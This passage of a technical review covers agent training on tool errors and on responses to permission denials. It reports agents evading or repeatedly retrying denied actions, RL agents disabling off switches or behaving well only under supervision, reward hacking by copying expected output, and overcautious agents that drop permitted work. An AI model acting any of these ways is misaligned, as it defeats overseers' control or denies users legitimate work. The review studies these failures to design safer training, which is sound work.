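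### Where distillation breaks down for agents

In a long task, an error message often shows where the agent noticed a problem rather than where it made the mistake. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, give the example of a customer-service agent that made up a customer's details and used them in a search, which returned "user not found". A teacher that saw this reply concentrated on changing the invented details, but the actual mistake was choosing that search tool.

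The team's method, HINT, has the model read the whole rollout and its final result, then write a short diagnosis of each turn. The teacher receives the diagnosis of one turn at a time. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-4B. The training tasks came from the shop and WebShop, a simulated shopping site, but not from the airline.

| Training | Shop customer service | Airline customer service | WebShop |
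|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 12.0% | 21.8% |
| Teacher sees the reply to the call | 30.4% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Teacher sees a complete successful attempt | 22.5% | 8.5% | 17.4% |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 17.8% | 65.0% |
| HINT | 34.9% | 19.6% | 68.8% |

Training on the raw replies helped, but less than training on task scores with GRPO. This was also true for a larger model with 30 billion parameters, where training on raw replies raised the shop score from 33.6% to 34.5%, while GRPO reached 47.9%.

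Giving the teacher the complete successful attempt did harm because it contained later steps that the student couldn't know about. The teacher favoured actions that matched the demonstration, whether or not they made sense in the student's situation. HINT avoids this by giving the teacher a conclusion about one turn instead of the steps that followed. HINT also took about half the computing time of GRPO and needs one rollout per task, whereas GRPO used eight.

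About a third of HINT's diagnoses were wrong or empty. A wrong diagnosis affects training only through the teacher's probabilities for the student's own tokens, so it does less damage than if the student copied it. A model trained to imitate the corrected actions directly had a shop score of 29.1%, 5.8 points lower than HINT's.

Cursor also trains its model with hints about single turns. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a rollout in which the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives "Tool not found" and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the error hardly affects the final reward. The training program therefore inserts a hint at the faulty turn, beginning "Reminder: Available tools…" and listing them. The hint lowers the probability that the model calls the missing tool and raises the probability that it calls a valid one. The program then trains the model towards those probabilities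 without the hint, for that turn only, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole rollout.

This hint works well as a lesson because an agent normally has the list of tools when it acts. Cursor used the method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors. It didn't publish a comparison with and without the hints, so we don't know how much of Composer 2.5's improvement came from them.

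Other work finds more serious failures. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review self-distillation for mathematical reasoning and identify the main failure as *collapse*, in which the model produces an ever narrower range of solutions. *CEPO* (2026) reports that SDPO and a related method scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) found that the teacher was often better than the student, but the student didn't reliably learn from it. Instead, the student reasoned and searched in stock patterns that hardly depended on the question.

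*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) traces the trouble to the teacher's extra information, which influences the direction of every update. Its remedy lets the final score decide the direction and uses the teacher only to decide how much each token counts. If $A$ is the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt, a token's advantage becomes

$$\hat A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big]$$

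The weight $w_t$ depends on the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, and $\lambda$ sets the teacher's influence. In a failed attempt, a token is penalized more if the teacher assigns it a low probability. But the formula multiplies everything by $A$, so if every attempt in a group fails and $A$ is zero, the model again learns nothing. The remedy therefore lacks SDPO's ability to learn before the first success.

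### Prediction: learning what a command will do

When GRPO trains an agent, the observations are in the context, but the loss covers only the tokens that the model wrote. ECHO, which Shrivastava and colleagues developed at Microsoft Research, adds a second loss on the terminal's output, so the model also learns to predict what its commands will return:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{O}'}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

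Here $\mathcal{O}$ contains all the observation tokens and $\mathcal{O}'$ those the model has to predict. When an agent runs a script with a misspelled file name, ECHO raises the probability the model assigns to the resulting error after that command, even if all 16 attempts at the task fail. The method needs no extra rollouts and almost no extra computation, because GRPO already processes the whole text.

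ECHO trains the model to predict a command's result. The idea is that learning this also helps the model choose better commands, because both abilities depend on the same weights. ECHO doesn't directly train the model to fix errors.

The team tried seven values of $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.2. Values from 0.01 to 0.05 were useful, and the reported results use 0.05. Below that range, the prediction loss had no reliable effect. At 0.1 the agent stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 training could collapse into rollouts whose output was easy to predict but useless for the task. Wang's ALFWorld agent, which earned an extra reward for its predictions, failed in a similar way. ECHO doesn't reward the agent for choosing predictable commands, but a prediction loss with too much weight can still overwhelm the training on tasks.

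TerminalBench-2.0 has 89 difficult command-line tasks. The table gives the share of successful attempts, with five attempts per task. OpenThinker is a version of Qwen3-8B that had already been trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.57% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| OpenThinker | 5.62% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.27% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

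ECHO roughly doubled GRPO's score for two of the models, but the scores remain low. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 23 of 445 attempts with ECHO, up from 12 with GRPO, and OpenThinker succeeded in one more attempt. An easier set of 100 tasks, similar to those in training, gives firmer evidence. Scores on these tasks rose from 54.9% to 63.7% for Qwen3-8B, from 63.5% to 73.1% for OpenThinker and from 60.3% to 65.0% for Qwen3-14B.

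The models did learn to predict the terminal's output. The team tested them on rollouts by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, so they couldn't succeed just by learning patterns specific to their own rollouts. On tasks like those in training, Qwen3-8B's average loss per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07, meaning the typical probability it gave each correct token rose from about 75% to 93%. On unfamiliar tasks the improvement was smaller, and GRPO alone barely changed the predictions.

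### Why fixed warnings teach little

Shrivastava and colleagues left one kind of observation out of the prediction loss, the warnings that the harness added when it couldn't parse the model's call. These warnings came from a fixed set, and the model memorised them within about 60 training steps, after which it learned almost nothing from them.

The reason is that the loss is small on tokens the model already predicts well. If the model gives the next token a probability of 0.99, the loss is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 and the update is tiny. If it gives the name of the missing file a probability of 0.30, the loss is −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.20 and the update is larger. Once the model has learned the wording of a fixed message, all it can still learn from the message is when to expect it.

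An exit code of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and less if the model can already guess it. The details in an error trace change with every task, so a model can learn much more from them than from an exit code.

Detailed output alone isn't enough, however. The team trained its best 8-billion-parameter model for up to 100 more steps on the prediction loss alone, without task scores. Success rose by 10.0 percentage points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 points on another set of terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on a third. These figures use the best checkpoint for each set, which makes the results look somewhat better. The Python tasks produce traces and printed values closely related to the last command, while the third set depends more on files, settings and processes that the output doesn't show.

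In all three tests, the team kept only rollouts in which every tool call was valid. On hard tasks, the unfiltered rollouts contained so many malformed calls and unproductive loops that the model would mainly have learned to predict those. Without task scores, then, this kind of training works only for a model that already makes mostly valid calls.

### Trying alternatives to an expert's actions

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Early Experience, that also trains on results without task scores but starts from expert demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, the model proposes several other actions, and the program runs them and records what happens. For example, if the expert entered a valid date on a flight-booking site, the model might try an invalid one and receive the site's error message.

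The team used these records in two ways. In one, the model first learned to predict the result of each action, as in ECHO, and then learned to imitate the expert. In the other, the model compared the results of the expert's action with those of an alternative and wrote an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. It then trained on the explanation followed by the expert's action. In an online shop, for example, the model might explain that a $15 shirt is the better choice because a $30 one exceeds the customer's $20 limit.

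The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on five of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Imitation only | With prediction | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| τ-bench | 35.9% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| WebShop | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both versions beat imitation for all three models on all eight benchmarks. They also provided a better starting point for reinforcement learning with GRPO on the three benchmarks where the team tried it. On WebShop, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation of the full set.

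The explanations helped only when they described real results. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success rate on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%, probably because it learned from reasons it had made up. Trying two to four alternatives per step worked best. With more, the explanations became less useful because some alternatives worked as well as the expert's action.

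*EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reverses the prediction task and uses no demonstrations. A program runs a random series of database operations and shows the agent only the output, and the agent has to find operations that reproduce it. This practice improved later training on data analysis, but only when the program also checked the agent's answer on altered copies of the database. Without that check, agents stopped querying the data and wrote out the expected output.

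### Combining prediction and distillation

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, train one model both to predict each observation, as in ECHO, and to match a teacher that has seen the observation, as in SDPO. Training uses no task scores. With Qwen3-8B, this method's success rate on the τ-bench shop tasks was 6.4 percentage points higher than SDPO's and 4.1 points higher than GRPO's. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, it beat SDPO by 10.71 points and GRPO by 3.57.

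SDPO alone was 2.3 points behind GRPO on τ-bench and about 7 points behind on AppWorld. This fits the weak results Liu, Zhang and colleagues got with raw replies. Guo and colleagues found that training a model to predict the environment made it a better teacher, and that distillation improved its predictions. If this result holds up, a developer without task scores should use both kinds of training together.

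### What each method needs

Most of these measurements come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Composer 2.5 is much larger, but Cursor didn't measure the effect of its hints separately. Distillation should benefit most from a stronger model, because the teacher's quality depends on how well the model interprets the error. It is less clear whether prediction will keep helping, since a frontier model may already predict most terminal output well.

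A developer's choice also depends on the available data. In the table, "extra rollouts" means attempts or actions beyond those in ordinary training.

| Method | Known right answer | Task score | Capable starting model | Extra rollouts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission-GRPO | Yes, the correct call at each step | Computed from the correct call | No, it helped at 1.7 billion parameters | Yes, a new group after a failure | The model practises with clearer errors than real tools return |
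| Experiential Reinforcement Learning | Only if the score depends on one | Yes | Yes, to write useful reflections | A second attempt, but fewer first ones | Wrong reflections persist, or the model learns to guess facts it can't know |
| SDPO | No | Not required, but successful attempts help a lot | Yes | No | The teacher misreads the error or relies on information the student won't have |
| HINT | No | Yes | Yes, to diagnose its own turns | No, one rollout per task is enough | Many diagnoses are wrong or empty |
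| Composer 2.5's hints | Enough to write a correct hint | Not for the hint itself | Yes, to make use of the hint | No | A wrong hint trains the wrong action |
| ECHO | No | Yes, except in some further training | Only when training without scores | No | Too much weight on prediction leads to predictable, useless rollouts |
| Early Experience | Yes, expert demonstrations | No | No, it helped at 3 billion parameters | Yes, several actions at each expert step | The model explains away alternatives that were just as good |

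## What to teach when an action is denied

Training that rewards an agent for getting past errors teaches the wrong lesson when the error is a denial. In the release example, the agent was right to look for the missing program `twine`, because nobody objected to checking the package. But when the service refused to delete version 1.9.0, it was rejecting the deletion itself.

Lian and colleagues argue that a denial should cover a call's *effect*, the change that the access rule is meant to govern, no matter which call would produce it. The agent should therefore stop pursuing that effect, tell the user about the denial, ask whether someone could grant permission, and finish any work the denial doesn't cover. Lian and colleagues also found that agents become much more likely to complete the denied action when advice on recovering from faults appears beside the denial.

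An agent can often still do most of a task after one of its actions is denied. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. After the denial, the agent can still list the old branches and ask the user which ones to delete.

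Task success is a poor measure of whether an agent stays within its permitted scope. *ScopeBench* (2026) contains tasks that an agent can complete only by going outside that scope, so every pass is a violation, and training that rewarded passes on these tasks would reward violations. A failure doesn't show that the agent stayed within scope, since it may have tried to go outside it and failed.

### Which learning rules adapt to an intervention

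Well before language agents were common, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studied a similar problem, how to interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In the paper's example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot gets no reward for the trip. If the robot treats the shutdowns as part of its task, the average reward for going outside is only 0.5, so it learns to stay inside, although its owner wanted the outside work more.

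Whether an agent learns this depends on its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. When an action earns a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, they move its value towards

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{run}})$$

where $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards and $a'_{\text{run}}$ is the action that actually runs next.

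Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with two actions. In the starting state, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a second state, while action $b$ gives 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, $a$ gives 1 again, but at least half the time a supervisor interrupts and forces the agent to take $b$, which gives no reward there. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.5$, so each step of delay halves the value of a reward.

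Without interruptions, always choosing $a$ is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always choosing $b$ is worth 1.8. With interruptions, choosing $a$ is worth at most 1.75: 1 for the first step, 0.25 for the second and no more than 0.5 for all later steps. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore prefers $b$ and never enters the state where the supervisor can interrupt it.

Sarsa learns to prefer $b$ because its calculation uses the forced action. Q-learning uses the best action in the second state, whether or not the supervisor allowed that action, so it still values $a$ at 2 and keeps choosing $a$. Sarsa does the same if it is changed slightly to use the action that the agent's own policy would have chosen instead of the forced one.

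The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action repeatedly in every state, so the supervisor must sometimes allow actions it would otherwise deny. An access rule that always blocks the same call violates this condition because the agent never learns what reward the call would have produced.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any system that changes an agent's action before it runs. In their account, an agent can learn to avoid such changes either by steering towards situations with less supervision or by adjusting its behaviour so that it doesn't trigger the supervisor.

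In one experiment, an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. The real task offers more points, and in both tasks, exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more than doing the work properly. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the attempt and the agent loses 3 points, whereas doing the real task properly would have earned it 2.

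In two further experiments, the agent crosses a small grid. One grid has a button that disables the agent's off switch. The other has a bottle of whisky, which gives the agent a small reward but makes many of its later actions random.

| Learning rule | What it learns from | Supervised task | Heads for the off-switch button | Heads for the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | Exploits the flaw and gets caught (−3) | No | Yes |
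| Virtual Sarsa | The next action its own policy would choose | Exploits the flaw and gets caught (−3) | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action that actually ran | Chooses the unsupervised simulation (1) | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | The total reward only | Behaves well only in the supervisor's simulation (3) | Yes | No |

Agents trained with rules that ignore interventions leave the off switch alone, but they also ignore the damage done by the whisky. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best choices in the supervised task despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward.

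Neither paper covers GRPO, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safe to interrupt. GRPO probably resembles the evolution strategy more than Q-learning, because it compares the rewards of whole attempts. The way harnesses record denials also suggests that a language agent would adapt to them. Q-learning ignores an intervention when its record shows the action that ran instead of the one the agent chose. A language agent's record shows the call the model wrote, followed by the denial, so the denial looks like any other response from the environment. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would also adapt to an intervention recorded this way.

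Language agents are likely to adapt to denials during training. This is partly desirable, since an agent that ignored denials would keep proposing the same forbidden call. The reward determines whether the agent adapts by changing its plan or by evading the supervisor.

### Replacing the forbidden action

Another line of work blocks the unsafe action and substitutes a safe one. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built a program called a *shield* from a set of safety rules and a rough model of the environment. The shield can either offer the agent only safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe choice after the agent makes it.

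A shield has to block actions that could cause a violation later. In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank, and each new valve setting has to last at least three seconds. Up to two litres a second can flow in, so the shield forbids opening the valve once the tank holds more than 93 litres.

When the shield replaces an action, the training program must still assign a reward to the agent's original choice. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The first is a penalty, which teaches the agent that its choice was unsafe but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid it. The second is to give the unsafe choice the same reward as the safe action that replaced it. The agent then has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions, since the shield always corrects them. With either option, the shield has to stay in place after training.

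The experiments give some support to training without penalties. In a grid world with a moving opponent, some agents could submit their top three actions in order, and the shield ran the first safe one. Only the agent that could submit three actions and was trained without penalties found the best path. The others learned worse paths. In a driving simulation, a shielded agent trained without penalties never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

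Replacing a denied action with a safe one suits a valve or a steering wheel better than a language agent. A car can brake instead of driving into a wall, but deleting a release has no such natural substitute. If the harness ran a harmless command instead and didn't tell the model, the agent would report a deletion that never happened. Leaving forbidden tools out of the prompt works better, but it doesn't help when a tool is allowed for some files or customers and forbidden for others.

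### Four rewards for the same denial

Suppose a user asks an agent to publish version 2.0.0 and delete version 1.9.0, and the service denies the deletion. The ordinary task score gives 0.5 for each of the two actions. The table compares that score with three alternatives.

The second column subtracts 0.2 for each denial. The third assumes that a shield replaces every action that would remove the old release. The last gives 0.5 for publishing and 0.5 for accurately reporting the denied deletion, and subtracts 1 if the old release disappears.

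| What the agent does | Task score only | Penalty per denial | Replacement | Credit for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes, reports the denial and asks for a maintainer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Publishes and gets the old release removed anyway | 1.0 | 0.8 | Not possible | −0.5 |
| Publishes and doesn't mention the denial | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Publishes and never tries the deletion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
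| Reports the denial but publishes nothing | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the task score is the only reward, an agent scores highest by defying the denial. Suppose two of eight attempts do this and the other six publish and report. GRPO then gives the two an advantage of +1.73 each and the six honest ones −0.58 each, so training makes honest reporting less likely, even though nobody intended to punish it.

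*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) shows how a reward for right answers can leave an agent unable to stop. A search tool refused to return results for questions it couldn't answer. With these refusals, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 24.4% without them. Search-R1, whose training never rewarded the answer "unknown", declined in fewer than 1% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also declined only 3.2% of the time, so training is not the whole explanation. The tool refused because information was missing, not because the agent lacked permission, but the choice between stopping and continuing is similar.

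With **a penalty for each denial**, defying the denial still gets the highest reward, 0.8. Among the honest options, never trying the deletion now scores higher than trying it and reporting the result. That is the wrong lesson when the agent couldn't have known it lacked permission. The penalty also applies to false denials, so the agent learns to avoid actions its user would have allowed. It makes more sense to penalize repeating a call after it was denied, because by then the agent knows it lacks permission.

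A shield that replaces denied actions with allowed ones removes the reward for defiance, provided that it detects every action with the forbidden effect. But the agent earns the same reward whether or not it reports the denial, so this reward doesn't teach honesty.

**Credit for stopping and reporting.** The desired behaviour scores highest only in this column. In the group of eight above, the six honest attempts now get +0.58 and the two defiant ones get −1.73. Publishing still matters, because an agent that gives up on the whole task loses half the reward.

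Crediting an agent for stopping to report a denial has another advantage over penalizing the denied call. The agent usually can't tell a false denial from a correct one, and stopping to report is right in both cases, so the developer can reward the report without finding out whether the denial was justified.

An agent could still try to get the credit dishonestly, for example by proposing a forbidden action that the task never called for, just to report the denial. The training program should therefore give the credit once per task, only for an action that the user's request involved, and only if the harness's log contains the denial. An agent that already knows about the prohibition from a rule or a stored lesson should get the same credit for reporting it without trying the action. A program can check the log and the final state, but judging whether the message is accurate will often take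 a second model, which can also make mistakes.

### Training results so far

Few published training results on denials exist. Two studies from 2026 come closest, and they mainly teach agents to propose fewer forbidden actions.

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) rewards the outcome and also scores individual actions. Fixed rules check each action, and one of them forbids repeating a request that was just refused. A violation puts a penalty on the tokens of that action, while a required step, such as checking a condition before making a change, earns a credit. The training program normalises the action scores separately from the outcome reward, as Wang, An and colleagues did with tool errors.

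On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained on outcomes alone broke the rules in nearly every attempt. Adding the action scores cut violations almost to zero, and success stayed high. When Li and Shi trained with penalties and no outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing avoids all penalties. Training with penalties and an outcome reward gave unreliable results without the matching credits or a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour.

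They also trained Qwen3-4B on real command-line tasks, with penalties for destructive commands. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13, so the agent hadn't become passive. But it completed only about 10% of the tasks, compared with 12% after training on outcomes alone. The result shows that a weak agent can become less destructive, but it doesn't show how the penalties would affect an agent that usually succeeds.

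*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) used an access check to supervise training. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results can contain instructions planted by an attacker. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each group of tasks, and a program turned each policy into a *gate* that can deny tool calls.

Qwen3-8B attempted the training tasks without the gate. The gate then checked the recorded attempts and marked each call it would have denied. Yu paired successful attempts without such calls with violating attempts at the same task, cutting off the violating ones right after the forbidden call. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse examples, then made the compliant attempts more likely relative to the violating ones.

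The table compares this with other choices of worse examples, on new user tasks with the gate switched off.

| Worse examples in the pairs | Attempts with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Failures without a violation | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Attempts in which the attack succeeded | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
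| Attempts that the gate would have denied | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

The gate's verdicts contained useful information. When the gate was switched back on, it intervened in 8.8% of the trained model's attempts, down from 39.2%. The model's rule violations also fell from 34.8% to 16.7% on office tasks that Yu had left out of training.

But the agent also learned to avoid some permitted actions. Permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts. On the travel tasks, its completion rate fell from 33.3% to 16.7%, and it stopped creating calendar entries. In a separate experiment on airline customer service, a model trained on such pairs changed no bookings in 60 conversations. It still solved 31.7% of the tasks, presumably those where the right outcome was to change nothing.

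Yu traces part of the problem to the training examples. To learn when a transfer is forbidden, the model needs examples of both permitted and forbidden transfers. Otherwise it can fit the training data by never making transfers. The data for the banking tasks contained no permitted transfers, because the gate had wrongly objected to the only successful ones. Of 71 successful attempts with a marked violation, 26 were marked because the gate wrongly refused the change the user had asked for.

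Yu recommends checking, before training, whether the gate would deny any requested actions in the untrained model's successful attempts. This check takes little work and would have caught those cases. Adding more permitted examples may not be enough, though. The data already contained 25 permitted calendar entries, and when Yu limited the number of forbidden examples per tool, overall completion rose to 43.9% but the travel tasks didn't improve.

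The agent never received a denial during this training because the gate checked its attempts only after they ended. The worse examples stop at the forbidden call and the better ones contain no forbidden calls, so none show what to do after a denial. To teach that, a developer has to let the gate deny calls during the attempts and reward the agent for responding well.

### How much credit asking should earn

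If asking for permission earns too little, the agent will guess. If it earns too much, the agent will ask about everything. Suppose an action earns 1 if it is permitted and costs $L$ if it isn't, and asking earns $c$ either way. An agent that believes the action is permitted with probability $q$ does better by acting only if

$$q - (1-q)L > c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q > \frac{c+L}{1+L}$$

With a violation penalty of $L = 1$ and no credit for asking, the agent should act whenever it is more than 50% sure. With a credit of 0.6, it should act only when it is more than 80% sure, and with a credit of 1 it should always ask. If the action could do serious damage, say $L = 9$, the threshold with a credit of 0.6 is 96%. The developer can therefore keep the credit moderate and make the agent more careful by setting a larger penalty for more harmful violations.

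Current models sometimes act when they should ask, and sometimes ask when they are allowed to act. *DelegationBench* (2026) gave models a standing policy and let them act or ask. They chose correctly 99.7% of the time when the policy required asking, but only 73.5% of the time when it permitted acting. The gap varied by type of task. Some models asked again after the user had approved the action.

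Extra caution has a downside. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) measured unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, such as repeating and widening checks. Developers would have accepted the result unchanged in 38% of runs with this work and 78% of runs without it.

Telling an agent that it may stop does not reliably make it stop at the right times. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on analysis tasks in which they should stop if a prerequisite had failed and continue otherwise. Permission to stop raised the number of paired decisions that OpenAI's Astra got right from 2.3 to 10.0 out of 16, but it also made agents stop in some cases where they should have continued. Even with permission, 12 of 13 agents stopped correctly less than half the time.

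A training set should include tasks in which the agent may act without asking, tasks in which it asks and is approved, and tasks in which it asks and is refused. The agent should lose reward for asking again after an approval or for reopening the matter without new information after a refusal.

### What deployed agents do after a denial

When Claude Code's auto mode denies an action, it gives the model the reason and tells it to find a safer path without getting around the block. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes this as redirecting Claude to a different approach. That wording fits the task as a whole, but the model shouldn't look for a different way to produce the forbidden effect.

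If an agent reaches 3 consecutive denials or 20 in total while running unattended, the harness ends the process because nobody is available to step in. Anthropic describes these limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

The two limits respond to different patterns. At auto mode's published rate of false denials, an agent making only harmless calls would make about 5,000 calls on average before reaching 20 denials. Three in a row would be very unlikely if the errors were independent, so three consecutive denials usually mean that the agent keeps trying after being denied or that the classifier keeps misjudging the same legitimate step, and a person can sort out either problem.

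If developers count a session that ends with a question to the user as a failure during training, the agent learns not to ask. It would be better to pause the attempt, supply an answer from a simulated user and score what the agent does next.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access control system that treats denials as a normal part of an agent's work. In "Ask" mode, the agent requests the missing permission and shows the user exactly which access the system denied. In "Skip" mode, it suggests a way to continue without the protected resource or asks the user how to proceed. Sharma and Grossman consider these two modes the most secure when users create the permissions themselves. In two other modes, a language model works out the missing permissions. One waits for the user's approval, and the other, which Sharma and Grossman call not secure at all, grants the permissions automatically.

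AC4A also calculates which permissions a denied request is missing. Suppose an agent has permission to read a user's calendar for January and requests the events for January and February. The system denies the request and shows the user that only access to February is missing. The agent can then ask for February alone and report on January in the meantime. Such a specific request is easier to judge than a general request for access to the calendar.

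The modes are instructions in the agent's prompt, so the model may not follow them. If it doesn't, the permission check still blocks the access.

Some evidence suggests that agents stop when a control blocks them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents behind an enforced gate stopped and reported the refusal in all 15 runs on one type of task. But on another type, one agent sent seven denied requests before reporting that it needed a confirmation. In *Permission Denied*, agents that ran into a network restriction were denied an average of 10.5 times per attempt, so agents commonly keep trying in at least some settings.

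Agents can also stop when asking a question would be more useful. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) gave agents the harmless task of checking free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying access to agents. Claude Code agents declined even when their prompt said the owner had authorised the check, because they gave the server's notice more weight. Stopping was defensible given this conflict, and the natural next step was to ask the owner to confirm.

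Figures on this behaviour would fit naturally in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic says that the card for Claude Opus 4.6 documents overeager actions, but the company's account of auto mode gives only the classifier's error rates, not how often Claude respects a denial. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much of auto mode's safety comes from Claude respecting denials and how much from the classifier blocking further attempts.

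Other instructions in the prompt can weaken that restraint. Developers often tell agents to keep going until a task is complete, because this improves results on long tasks. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested the effect on tasks that had no permitted solution. Telling agents to persist raised the share of runs with a violation from 38.9% to 68.8% across three open-weight models, and from zero to 27.1% in a commercial one. Telling agents to document their actions reduced violations when no user was present, but across the open-weight models, having a user who asked questions reduced them more.

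## Testing whether the agent has learned

If an agent scores higher on tasks after training on its errors, it may be making fewer errors, recovering from more of them, or getting around denials more effectively. To tell these apart, a developer needs several measures and a comparison with the untrained agent.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of tasks that end in the right state | Skipped checks and forbidden shortcuts |
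| Recovery rate | Share of tasks completed among those with at least one failed call | Errors the agent no longer makes |
| Repeated failed calls | Exact repeats, and runs of three or more calls to the same failing tool | Whether a retry was the right step |
| Response to faults | Share of faults after which the agent takes a step that fits the cause | Nothing about denials |
| Response to denials | Forbidden effects, further attempts and accurate reports, counted separately | Whether the denial was correct |
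| Needless stopping | Share of permitted, solvable tasks that the agent gives up | Tasks it continues but gets wrong |
| Cost | Tokens, money and time, including failed attempts | Whether the extra work was useful |

Some benchmarks already report several measures side by side. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), for example, gives separate figures for success, invalid calls, rule violations, recovery and efficiency within a fixed budget.

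Even task success depends on what the checker requires. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) asked agents to read project files, create an issue and write a report in a private copy of GitLab, a service for managing software projects. Of 1,879 runs with a known outcome, 318 produced the right issue and report but failed the full requirements, nearly always because the agent had skipped files it was told to read. The prompt supplied the text of the report, so an agent could write it correctly without reading the files. In one set of 32 runs without faults, GPT-4.1 always reached the right final state but met every requirement in only 17.

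Software can record how an agent responds to a failed tool call without needing a judge. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) records whether the next call goes to the same tool, goes to a different one, or is never made. The results depend heavily on the harness. Agents switched tools after 68% of failures in one harness, while in another they made no further call after 49% of failures but still finished the run. Neither response is better in itself, because recovery depends on whether the response fits the cause of the failure, according to *Beyond Function Calling* (2026). That study gave agents that had failed a task either ten more rounds or a description of what was wrong with the tools. The description helped so much that the study identifies diagnosis as the main bottleneck.

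Counting failed calls is also useful. For most models in *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), task success was lower when there were more tool-call errors. This doesn't prove that the errors caused the failures, since hard tasks produce more of both.

For denials, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends separating blocked requests, actual violations, and permitted plans that the system wrongly rejected. A single blocked request may be an honest attempt. The agent's next steps should be scored separately, because stopping and reporting can be right even when the task fails.

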